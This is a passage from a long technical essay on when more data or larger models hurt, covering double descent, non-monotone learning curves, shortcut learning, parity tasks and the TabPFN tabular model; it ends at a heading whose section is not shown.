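Textbooks long described test error as a U-shaped function of model size, because a model that is too small misses the pattern and one that is too large fits the noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that error can fall again as models grow further, a pattern they named double descent. In one experiment, they trained a model on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The model learned only the weights on N random features of each image (fixed, wave-like functions of the pixels). As N grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak of about 90% at N = 10,000, no better than guessing among ten digits, and then fell below its earlier minimum. The peak lies at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can only just fit every training example.

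A network with one trained hidden layer behaved similarly on 4,000 digits. Its threshold was near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, which matches the number of examples times the number of classes. By the same count, fitting all of ImageNet takes about a billion parameters, so many image classifiers never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues also found a peak in test error for random forests when they grew a single tree until it fitted every example, then added more trees. Whether error falls again as trees are added depends on the task. On the x problem, a large forest of fully grown trees has the same 66.7% accuracy as one tree.

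In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in modern networks. They trained ResNets and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and transformers on translation. In the image experiments, they replaced up to about a fifth of the training labels with random wrong ones. Their central idea is effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error. Test error peaks where this number is close to the size of the training set. An experimenter can cross that point in three ways.

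Widening a network can raise its test error near the interpolation threshold, the size at which it can just fit its training data. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with the original labels, test error had a flat stretch near this threshold, which grew into a peak with added label noise. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even without added noise.

Longer training also raises the effective complexity. With noisy labels, a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again over thousands of epochs. A medium-sized network's test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best, while a small network's kept falling.

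The third way is to change the amount of data. More examples lower the whole curve, but they also take more capacity to fit, so the peak moves towards larger networks. A network that was past the peak can then end up at it. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000, and some convolutional networks did not improve with four times as many images.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to the threshold. Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, repeated the experiment on 4,000 digits with a different training recipe, and training error neared zero at about 15 hidden units, or 12,000 parameters. Test error peaked clearly with 10% or 20% label noise but did not peak with the original labels.

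Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold there is effectively only one way to fit the data, and making it fit noisy labels badly distorts the rest of the function. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to find a smooth one. In an example from Belkin and colleagues with ten points on a line, a model with 4,000 random ReLU features passed through the points more smoothly than one with 40, and its weight vector was less than a quarter as long. But a smooth curve still has to pass through the noisy labels, which is why overfitting on the x problem stays tempered at any width.

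Double descent probably doesn't explain why the large network got worse with more data. It would make the network's error rise to a peak as the sample approached the largest number of points it could fit, but Franco and colleagues scored each network at its best epoch, which should have removed most of that peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent is no longer expected once developers use standard practices such as early stopping, and suggests this as one reason scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally don't show it.

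### A peak that can be calculated

Linear regression has the same peak, and there it can be calculated exactly. Suppose each input has 100 independent standard normal features. The output is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance 1, and the true weights form a vector β of length 1. With fewer than 100 examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyses this estimator for large numbers of features. The excess error is the squared distance between the learned weights and β, and it has two parts.

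The first is missing signal. The n examples span only n of β's 100 dimensions, so on average the model misses a fraction 1 − n/100 of β's squared length.

The second part comes from fitting the noise. To fit the noise in one example without disturbing the others, the model can use only the part of that example that is perpendicular to all the rest. If this part has length r, fitting one unit of noise moves the weights by 1/r. The other n − 1 examples take up n − 1 directions, so r² is a sum of 101 − n squared normal variables, and the average of 1/r² is 1/(99 − n). Adding this up over n examples gives

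excess error = (1 − n/100) + n/(99 − n), for n below 99

As n approaches 100, hardly any of a new example is perpendicular to the others. If r happens to be 0.1, one unit of noise moves the weights by 10 and adds 100 to the excess error. From 99 to 101 examples the average is infinite. Above that, the weights that fit best are unique and the signal is no longer missing. The same argument, applied to features instead of examples, gives

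excess error = 100/(n − 101), for n above 101

| Examples | Missing signal | Fitted noise | Total | Total with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A model that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess error of 1, so least squares needs more than 201 examples to beat it. With less noise, the curve shows full double descent. At a noise variance of 0.01, the excess error falls to 0.20 at 89 examples, rises back to 1.0 at 98, and falls again to 0.11 at 110.

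The last column of the table uses ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights to the training loss. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that the best λ in this setting is the number of features times the noise variance, divided by the squared length of β. Here that is 100, whatever the number of examples. The excess error is then the average of

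Σ 1/(s² + 100)

where the sum runs over the 100 singular values s of the data, which measure how strongly the examples cover each direction. Without the penalty, fitted noise contributes 1/s² in each direction the examples cover, which explodes when s is close to zero. With it, no direction can contribute more than 1/100. A new example can never lower a singular value, so more data can never raise the error. For many features the sum is close to (√(g² + 4) − g)/2, where g is the number of examples per feature, and this gives the figures in the table.

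The paper also proves that larger models never do worse when the penalty is tuned and the features are random projections of the input. In experiments, tuning had a similar effect on convolutional networks. But more data can still raise the error after tuning. In one counterexample with two features, one clean and one very noisy, the best single penalty gives a slightly higher error with two examples than with one, because the clean feature needs a small penalty and the noisy one needs a large penalty.

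### What happens inside the networks

The linear case explains why a peak exists but not how a deep network gets past it. Recent work suggests this depends on how large networks store wrong labels. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. It then learned the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again. The two smaller networks eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well but had no second descent, so completely fitting wrong labels is not enough to produce a second descent.

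As training went on, correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class produced increasingly different activity in the later layers. This is compatible with Gu and colleagues' finding that, in wide networks, a mislabelled image usually lay among correctly labelled images of its true class. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of networks trained from different random starts. The hidden layers of the two networks had little in common near the peak but were nearly equivalent in very large networks, even with noisy labels. The noise mostly affected the final scores.

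These are correlations, and all three studies used images. A network can treat a picture of a frog labelled "truck" as an exception because the picture still looks like a frog, but it can't do that with the noisy labels of the x problem.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that double descent doesn't need an explanation specific to deep learning, since linear models show it too. Past the interpolation threshold, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible. On this view, a network with more parameters can be simpler, so plotting error against parameter count is misleading.

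### How often ordinary learning curves misbehave

Most of these experiments were designed to find a peak. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) instead measured learning curves for 28 standard learning methods on 265 classification datasets, mostly tables of the kind found in business or medicine. They started with 16 training examples, increased the number by about 9% at a time, and repeated each measurement on 25 splits of the data.

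They tested whether each curve was non-monotone or non-convex. A curve is non-monotone if error rises anywhere. They found the two sample sizes between which average error rose most, then ran a paired t-test across the 25 splits. Choosing the pair with the largest rise makes false positives more likely, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of pairs. A curve with 60 sample sizes has 1,770 pairs, so its p-value must be below about 0.00003. A curve is non-convex if a point lies above the straight line between an earlier and a later point, which means that improvement speeds up instead of slowing down. They tested for this in the same way, using triples of points.

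About 14% of curves had at least one fault, and about 10% were non-monotone. The method mattered far more than the dataset.

| Method | Faulty curves, raw features | Faulty curves, standardised features | Peaking, raw features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 42.6% | 8.3% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 37.7% | 24.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 27.9% | 16.6% | 8.3% |
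| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| Gradient boosting (trees added in sequence) | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

The test can falsely flag up to 5% of curves, so the figures for the tree-based methods are not evidence of a problem. Linear discriminant analysis is closely related to least squares, and its peaks came where the number of examples roughly equalled the number of features, as the calculation above predicts.

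The neural-network figure needs more caution because many of its peaks arose from the software, which leaves only one or a few examples in the last batch at certain sample sizes. With batches of 200, for instance, 401 examples leave a batch of one, and the update from it can spoil the fit. These peaks disappeared when Yan and colleagues standardised the features, giving each the same mean and spread. The phase transitions, which are sudden drops in error after a long stretch with little progress, also disappeared. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout and don't yet know how many of the faults would remain after tuning.

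Non-monotone learning curves are hard to extrapolate. A power law with a floor had a typical squared error more than ten times as large on these curves as on monotone ones. In the least-squares example, the excess error falls from 11.1 to 1.0 between 110 and 200 training examples, which looks like a power law with an exponent of 4. At 1,000 examples, that law predicts an excess error of 0.0016, about 70 times too low. Someone who had measured the error only at 50 and 90 examples would conclude that more data was harmful.

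### Dipping

Error falls again after a peak if the data keeps growing, but not after a dip. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022), drawing on work by Loog and Duin, attributes dips to a method that can't represent the best rule and optimises something other than the error rate. More data then brings the method closer to the optimum of that other objective rather than to the lowest error rate.

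In an invented example, two classes, A and B, are equally common. Every A lies at 1 on a line, while 90% of Bs lie at 0 and the other 10% at 100. The nearest-centroid method averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the closer average, so it divides the line with a single cut. The best single cut, at 0.5, misclassifies only the Bs at 100, an error rate of 5%.

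If the training set contains no distant B, the averages for A and B are 1 and 0, and the method finds this cut. Even one distant B among a few dozen raises the average for B above 1, so the method assigns everything at 0 to class A and the error rate is 45%. With m training examples of each class, the chance of seeing no distant B is 0.9^m, so the expected error is 0.45 − 0.40 × 0.9^m. That is 9% with one example per class, 21% with five, 31% with ten and almost 45% with fifty. With unlimited data, the average for B is 10 and the error is still 45%.

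Yan and colleagues found apparent dips in about 8% of their curves, including some for the nearest-centroid method, for which dips were previously known only in toy problems. They could not establish the causes, and they caution that some dips might reverse on longer curves. Loog and Duin's mechanism probably doesn't explain the large network's decline on the x problem, because that network can easily represent a switch at 0.5. Data from a different source can also lower accuracy, but in all the cases here the extra examples come from the same distribution.

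### Training repeatedly on the same text

Language-model developers meet a related problem when they run short of new text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that up to four epochs on the same text were almost as good as new text. Further repetition was worth less and less, until extra compute bought nothing. Their formula for the equivalent amount of new text is

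D′ = U × (1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−(K − 1)/15.39)))

where U is the number of different tokens and K the number of epochs. Four epochs count as 3.7 times the text, sixteen as 10.6 times, and no number of epochs as more than 16.4 times.

The constant may not carry over to other datasets. Lyu (2026) notes that the fit is imperfect and questions whether the value of repetition can be independent of the amount of text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, 2026) supports that doubt with a theory of linear regression and tests on language models. The number of epochs for which repeated data is nearly as good as new data depends on the size and distribution of the dataset, so the rule of four epochs is a poor guide for a dataset of a few thousand examples.

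In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the value of repeating data can shrink to zero but not below, so the formula can't describe a loss that rises. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty is larger for more repetitions, bigger networks and smaller datasets. Extra parameters still reduce the term A/N^α, but they raise the loss when the penalty grows by more than that term shrinks. The evidence comes from over 300 models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs.

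Regularisation moves this point, as it does in linear regression. Strong weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training, cut the overfitting coefficient by about 70%, and the best setting was about ten times stronger than usual. Past a certain number of epochs, the paper recommends using compute for a larger network instead of more repetition, so a shortage of data is not in itself a reason to choose a small network. Under the law proposed by Bryant (2026) in *Practical Scaling Laws*, the best plan uses smaller collections of text and more epochs as data becomes more expensive.

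Repeating examples can work better than adding new ones in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 128 passes over 400 worked solutions scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science questions than one trained for a single pass over 51,200 solutions. Both models processed the same number of examples. The comparison shows that one pass was too few for this task, not that the additional solutions were harmful.

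### Telling a temporary rise from a permanent one

A practitioner whose error has risen can find out more with a few extra runs:

1. Repeat each measurement with about 20 random starts and fresh samples of the training data. Choose the worst-looking pair of points using half the runs, and check the rise on the other half.
2. Plot training error beside test error. A double-descent peak comes where training error first gets close to zero. In the nearest-centroid example, training error is close to 45% when the damage is done.
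3. Move the threshold. If error rose with network size, double the training set, and a double-descent peak should shift towards larger networks. If it rose with data, widen the network, and the peak should shift towards larger samples.
4. Continue well past the suspected peak. In the least-squares example, twice the threshold was barely enough to match a model that always predicts zero.
5. Tune weight decay and the stopping time on separate validation data. Try strengths across several orders of magnitude, because Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, found that error can fall, rise and fall again as the penalty grows.

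A peak that moves in step 3 and is followed by lower error in step 4 is temporary. If error jumps at the threshold and then stays level, the network is fitting noise. Making the network larger won't fix this, but step 5 should. If error keeps rising with more data even after tuning, and training error stays high, that suggests dipping. The remedy is then a richer model or a training objective closer to the error rate. In the nearest-centroid example, choosing the cut that makes the fewest mistakes lowers the error to 5%, and allowing a second cut lowers it to zero.

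## When does a model score well without learning the underlying rule?

A low error rate does not show how a classifier arrives at its answers, even if the error has fallen steadily. A classifier can predict the right label without estimating the probability of each label correctly, or estimate the probabilities correctly without learning the rule that generates the labels. On the x problem, for example, a network that always gives a probability of 0.99 to A when x is above 0.5 and to B when x is below it reaches the best possible accuracy of 75%. But its cross-entropy is 1.16 nats, more than twice the minimum.

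A model can also give correct probabilities without learning the rule. Suppose every case carries a coloured tag, which is red for 90% of As and blue for 90% of Bs, whatever the value of x. At x = 0.4 the probability of A is normally 40%, but with a red tag it rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%. A classifier that combines x and the tag correctly is right 91% of the time. In a new batch with random tags, it is right only 59% of the time, although a classifier using only x could still reach 75%. In a batch with the colours swapped, its accuracy drops to 27%. Its probabilities were exactly right for the training data, but only the link between x and the class holds in all three batches. A test set with the same link between tag and class as the training set would not reveal the problem.

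### Logic problems with a built-in shortcut

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found this kind of failure in BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained it on short logic problems. Each problem lists facts about Alice, such as "Alice is happy", and rules, such as "if happy and tired, then sad". The model has to say whether a further statement about Alice follows. The adjectives are arbitrary, so knowing what they mean doesn't help. A problem's depth, which ranges from 0 to 6, is roughly the number of rules the solver must apply in a row.

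BERT is large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer applied the rules once, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10. They then trained BERT on problems generated in two ways to test whether it would learn such a solution. In the rules-first method, a program draws facts and rules at random and works out the answer. In the answers-first method, it first sets which adjectives are true, then picks facts and rules consistent with them. Either method can produce any problem in the set, and each supplied 560,000 examples.

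| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
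| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

One shortcut is to count the rules, which lets a network beat guessing. An extra rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements follow more often in problems with more rules. Among rules-first problems, the answer is "true" for 50% of those with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Answers-first problems show the same tendency, but its strength differs, so a network that has adjusted to one kind of problem makes mistakes on the other.

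Generating more examples the same way does not weaken the correlation between the number of rules and the answer, and it lets the network estimate that correlation more precisely. Removing the correlation requires changing how examples are sampled. Zhang and colleagues discarded examples until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80, so they had to generate ten times as many problems as they kept. At depth 6, training on the balanced set raised accuracy on answers-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, which suggests that relying on the number of rules caused some of the errors but not all of them.

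Balancing several shortcuts at once quickly increases the number of raw examples needed. If a share p of a group of problems is true, balancing keeps only 2(1 − p) of the group. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 91% are true, so a balanced set needs about 5.5 times as many raw examples. Fixing the average rule length as well raises the share to 97.5% and the factor to 20. Also fixing the number of rules raises them to 99.1% and 56.

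In the table, the network trained on rules-first problems was still 99.3% accurate on answers-first problems at depth 2, so it may have learned to chain a few rules and relied on statistics for longer chains. Zhang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that BERT has not learned to reason.

### What changed with newer models

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test, in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. They gave seven downloadable models lists of "either this or that" conditions and asked whether all the conditions in a list could hold together. A simple, fast algorithm always gives the right answer to this problem.

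One of the seven models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, is a clear example of getting labels right without learning the rule. On one set of solvable problems with ten conditions, it labeled every problem solvable but produced a valid solution for only 1.7% of them. On contradictory problems, it was right at most 20% of the time, apparently because it labeled nearly every problem solvable.

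The models trained to reason at length did much better on short problems. As the number of conditions rose from five to 100, the share of contradictions recognised fell from 100% to 77% for Qwen3-Next and from 92% to 40% for GPT-OSS. Most of these models also found valid solutions to the ten-condition problems. Unlike BERT, they are general-purpose systems that write out their reasoning.

Their decline on long problems is weaker evidence of a shortcut. A solver that follows the right method but makes an error on 1% of its steps would complete 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. Es-sebbani and colleagues also found that accuracy changed sharply when they altered a problem's logical structure but kept its surface statistics fixed. Length therefore can't be the only cause, though the altered problems may have needed longer chains of reasoning. The study also did not repeat the BERT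 experiment, which would require training a current model on problems from one generator and testing it on problems from the other.

Training on a narrow task can improve a model's performance without teaching it the intended skill. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that improved at tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning. An analysis of their internal activity attributed the improvement to better use of features already present in the prompt, not to strategy.

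### Parity, a task without shortcuts

In a parity task, the input is a string of n random bits, and the label depends on whether k particular bits contain an even or odd number of 1s. The learner has to find out which k bits matter. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets. A wrong set predicts each label correctly with probability ½, so the expected number of wrong sets that still fit after 20 examples is 27,405/2²⁰, or about 0.03. A learner that can check every set therefore needs only about 20 examples.

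Parity gives gradient descent almost no signal. A guess that includes three of the four right bits is correct exactly half the time, the same as a guess that includes none. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) calculates that, for a single unit with equal starting weights, the gradient on the relevant bits differs from that on the others by about n^(−(k−1)/2), or about 1/160 for n = 30 and k = 4. The average over B random examples fluctuates by about 1/√B, so detecting the difference takes about n^(k−1) examples, or 27,000, ignoring constants. In general, about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the relevant bits, but a method that relies on noisy averages needs on the order of n^k steps.

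Real networks come fairly close to that limit. Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on tasks with 10 to 30 bits, where only two to four bits mattered. With the best learning rate, every design solved every task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. In most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

The networks made progress even while the loss was flat. The weights on the relevant bits grew steadily, but the loss did not fall until those weights exceeded all the others. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have by luck if training were a random search. Extra width helped little. Barak and colleagues tried up to 3 million units, and beyond a certain width the typical number of training steps stopped falling, although very slow runs became rarer.

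These runs used fresh examples at every step. With a small fixed training set, a network of 100 units sometimes fitted every training label while its test accuracy stayed at chance, and learned the rule only much later. This delayed learning, known as grokking, occurred at intermediate sample sizes. Weight decay widened that range of sizes, but too much weight decay prevented learning.

Parity is therefore the reverse of the logic problems. No partial feature predicts the label, so a network can't score well without the rule.

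### A rule underneath memorised noise

A network can also contain the rule and still score badly. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and some of its labels were random wrong answers. Once networks were large enough to fit every label, including the wrong ones, larger networks generally did better on new pairs with correct labels.

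With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks did poorly on new pairs, but Liu and Lu found the rule in their weights. A network can do this kind of addition by treating each number as an angle on a circle, because angles also wrap around after a full turn. The weights of each hidden unit then follow a wave. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The discarded part of the weights held most of the memorised noise. In a transformer, a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong training labels from 100% to 36.8%.

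This noise is milder than it sounds because the correct answer still appears 20% of the time, while each of the 112 wrong answers appears only 0.7% of the time. The filter also depends on knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves. When Liu and Lu removed whole units without using that knowledge, accuracy improved much less.

On the x problem, averaging a label-copying network's answers over short stretches of x would also recover the right probabilities, but only someone who expects the probability to change smoothly with x would think to do this.

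### Larger networks and minority groups

The addition task offers no shortcut, so extra capacity could store the noise without displacing the rule. When the data contains a shortcut, extra capacity can make a network rely on it more. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied two image tasks with shortcuts. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, networks had to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men. In Waterbirds, they had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water. The researchers gave rare combinations, such as blond men, more weight in the training loss, and measured the error on the worst-performing group.

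In tests on CelebA that widened a network up to 96-fold, the narrowest version had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Versions wide enough to fit every training example had worst-group errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%.

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large network tends towards the solution that requires it to memorise the fewest examples. In their simulated data of 3,000 examples, a shortcut gives the right label for 90%, so a network that relies on it must memorise about 300 exceptions. The genuine signal is noisy and points the wrong way for about 16% of examples, so a network that relies on it must memorise about 480. The network therefore tends towards the shortcut. If the shortcut held for only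 half the examples, it would leave 1,500 exceptions to memorise, and the genuine signal would require less memorisation. In the simulations, larger models did improve on the worst group when the groups were the same size.

Giving the rare groups more weight can't prevent this once a network fits every example, because little training loss remains to be weighted. Discarding data works better. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and about the same average error as the small network trained on all the data.

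Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, limit how far this result extends. They trained image and language networks in the ordinary way, with no extra weight on rare groups, and larger networks did no worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. Networks trained from scratch did not improve with size.

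The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that, without the extra weight, networks of any size do badly on the worst group. The extra weight helps small networks because they can't memorise the exceptions, but large networks lose this benefit.

### Adding data from another hospital

More data can also strengthen a shortcut or create one. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each. They trained some networks on one hospital's images and others on two hospitals' images, then tested both kinds on images from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy on the worst group,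 even though it made the training data more like the test data.

The hospitals differ in how common each disease is. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of one collection and 1.3% of another, so recognising the hospital helps a network trained on both to guess the diagnosis. The hospital is also easy to recognise. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of the image. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the groups that this shortcut labels correctly and fell for the others.

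The cut-off for diagnosing a disease may explain part of the harm. If a network reports a disease only when its probability exceeds 50%, adding data from a hospital where the disease is rarer makes more true cases fall below that cut-off. The network may still read the images as well as before. Consistent with this, Compton and colleagues found more harm when the disease was rarer in the added data. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 16%, which suggests that the networks missed most of the sick patients in at least one hospital.

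They also discarded healthy patients from one hospital until the disease was equally common in both. Of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt performance, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45, but only 33 of those 45 beat training on a single hospital. Where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing made performance worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded useful data.

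### When broader data removes a shortcut

In the logic, photograph and X-ray experiments, the shortcut was a real pattern in the training data. Scale improves the fit to the distribution that the training data came from, and a classifier that fits that distribution well should use any pattern that predicts the label. Larger networks had lower average error in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, and an earlier study cited by Compton and colleagues found that adding X-rays from a second hospital raised average accuracy. Both averages could improve even if results for a minority got worse.

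Gwern makes the usual reply that sufficiently broad data makes shortcuts fail. The coloured-tag example shows when this is true. Suppose half the training data comes from a source where 90% of As have red tags, and half from a source where 90% of As have blue tags. If nothing in a case reveals its source, the colours cancel out, and the best classifier uses x alone. It scores 75% on both sources and on any new one with the same link between x and the class. But if the source is recognisable, the best classifier learns a separate link between colour and class for each source and scores 91% on both. On a third source with random tags, it scores 59% whichever link it uses.

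Broader data therefore helps when the shortcut fails often enough that learning the rule gives a lower training loss, and when the network can't detect which version of the shortcut applies. The X-rays don't meet the second condition because each hospital's images carry a recognisable mark. The mixed logic problems may not meet it either, since BERT handled both generators almost perfectly but failed on a slight variation of one of them.

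A random split of the pooled data can't detect such a failure, because every source appears in both the training and test sets. Holding out an entire hospital or problem generator can reveal it if the shortcut works differently there.

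## Does pretraining on many tasks help with small classification problems?

A defender of the scaling hypothesis can object that Franco and colleagues tested the wrong kind of scaling, because they enlarged a network trained only on one small dataset. *The Scaling Hypothesis* concerns simple networks trained on "diverse experiences", and Gwern expected networks trained on many tasks to acquire useful prior assumptions and need far fewer examples of a new task. On this view, a developer facing a small classification problem should first train a large network on many other kinds of problems, then give it the small dataset.

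This reply can be tested on tabular data, text classification, and simple tasks where larger language models did worse than smaller ones.

### Why trees used to win on tables

In tabular data, each row is a case and each column is a feature, such as a patient's age or weight. For years, the best choice for such data was usually gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the ones before. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree-based methods with four kinds of neural network on 45 datasets, using at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. They tried about 400 settings of each method on each dataset. The tree-based methods did better at every tuning budget, so a lack of tuning alone doesn't explain the networks' worse results.

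To find the cause, they altered the data and watched how the gap changed. When they smoothed the training labels to blur abrupt changes, the trees lost accuracy and the networks barely did. The trees had evidently been using irregular patterns that the networks missed. Adding columns of random numbers hurt plain networks more than trees. Finally, they replaced the columns with mixtures of columns, such as two different blends of "age" and "weight", and the networks outperformed the trees. A tree splits one column at a time, so it benefits when each column is meaningful by itself. A plain network learns equally well from the original columns or blends of them, so it has to learn from the data which columns matter.

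None of these handicaps applies to the x problem, which has one informative column and a probability that changes gradually. The fully grown forest does badly there instead. The result from Grinsztajn and colleagues is about moderately hard tables. They dropped datasets with fewer than four features and those on which a simple linear model did nearly as well as flexible models, so their benchmark would have excluded the x problem.

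It is also about networks that start from random parameters. Each one had to learn from 10,000 rows or fewer what patterns are common across tables, and pretraining might supply that kind of knowledge.

### How TabPFN works

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, pretrained a transformer called TabPFN entirely on invented tables. The procedure has four steps:

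1. A program invents a dataset. It picks a size, a number of columns and a level of difficulty, then draws a random causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. Random noise enters at the top of the graph. Each link transforms it with a small neural network, a decision tree or a division into categories, and adds more noise. Some quantities in the graph become the columns and another becomes the label.
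2. The program hides the labels of some rows. The transformer receives the whole table, predicts the hidden labels, and has its parameters adjusted to lower the loss.
3. Training repeats this on about 100 million invented datasets, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards.
4. For a real problem, the user supplies labelled rows and new rows without labels. The network returns probabilities for the new rows in a single pass, and its parameters do not change.

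The result approximates Bayesian prediction. During pretraining, the lowest average loss goes to a network that gives each hidden label its true probability given everything visible in the table. The network can't see which process θ generated the table, so that probability is an average over all the processes the program might have used, weighted by how well each explains the labelled rows:

p(y | x, data) = Σ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | data)

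The weights depend on how often the program produces each kind of process, so the choice of invented datasets acts as the prior.

### What such a model would output on the x problem

Suppose the program could generate only three processes, all equally often, in which the probability of A is x, 1 − x, or always one half. A user supplies four labelled points: A at x = 0.9, A at 0.7, B at 0.6 and B at 0.2. The first process gives these labels a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.202. The second gives them 0.004 and the third 0.063. Dividing each probability by their sum gives weights of 75%, 1% and 23%.

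At x = 0.8 the model would therefore give A a probability of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.23 × 0.5, which is about 0.72. This is between 0.5 and the correct 0.8 because four points are weak evidence. At x = 0.6 it would give A a probability of 0.57, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule would answer B because the only example there is a B. As examples accumulate, the first process gets almost all the weight and the model's output approaches x, with 75% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.5 nats.

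The real TabPFN weighs far more processes, so its curve would probably bend a little and settle more slowly. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on toy problems that involved predicting a number from one feature, and it followed smooth curves, steps and noisy functions well.

The 2025 TabPFN classifier has about 7 million parameters, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. Franco and colleagues' large network had only about 2 million, so it is harder to blame size for its failure on the x problem. But TabPFN never adjusts its parameters to the user's noisy labels, so it can't use its spare capacity to memorise the noise.

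A badly chosen prior would still do harm. If every invented dataset had a sharp cutoff and 1% label noise, an ideal model trained on them would place the cutoff near 0.5 and assign a probability of 0.99 to the favoured class on each side. It would be as overconfident as the 0.99 network described earlier, and neither more examples of the x problem nor more invented datasets of the same kind would correct it.

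### Results on real tables

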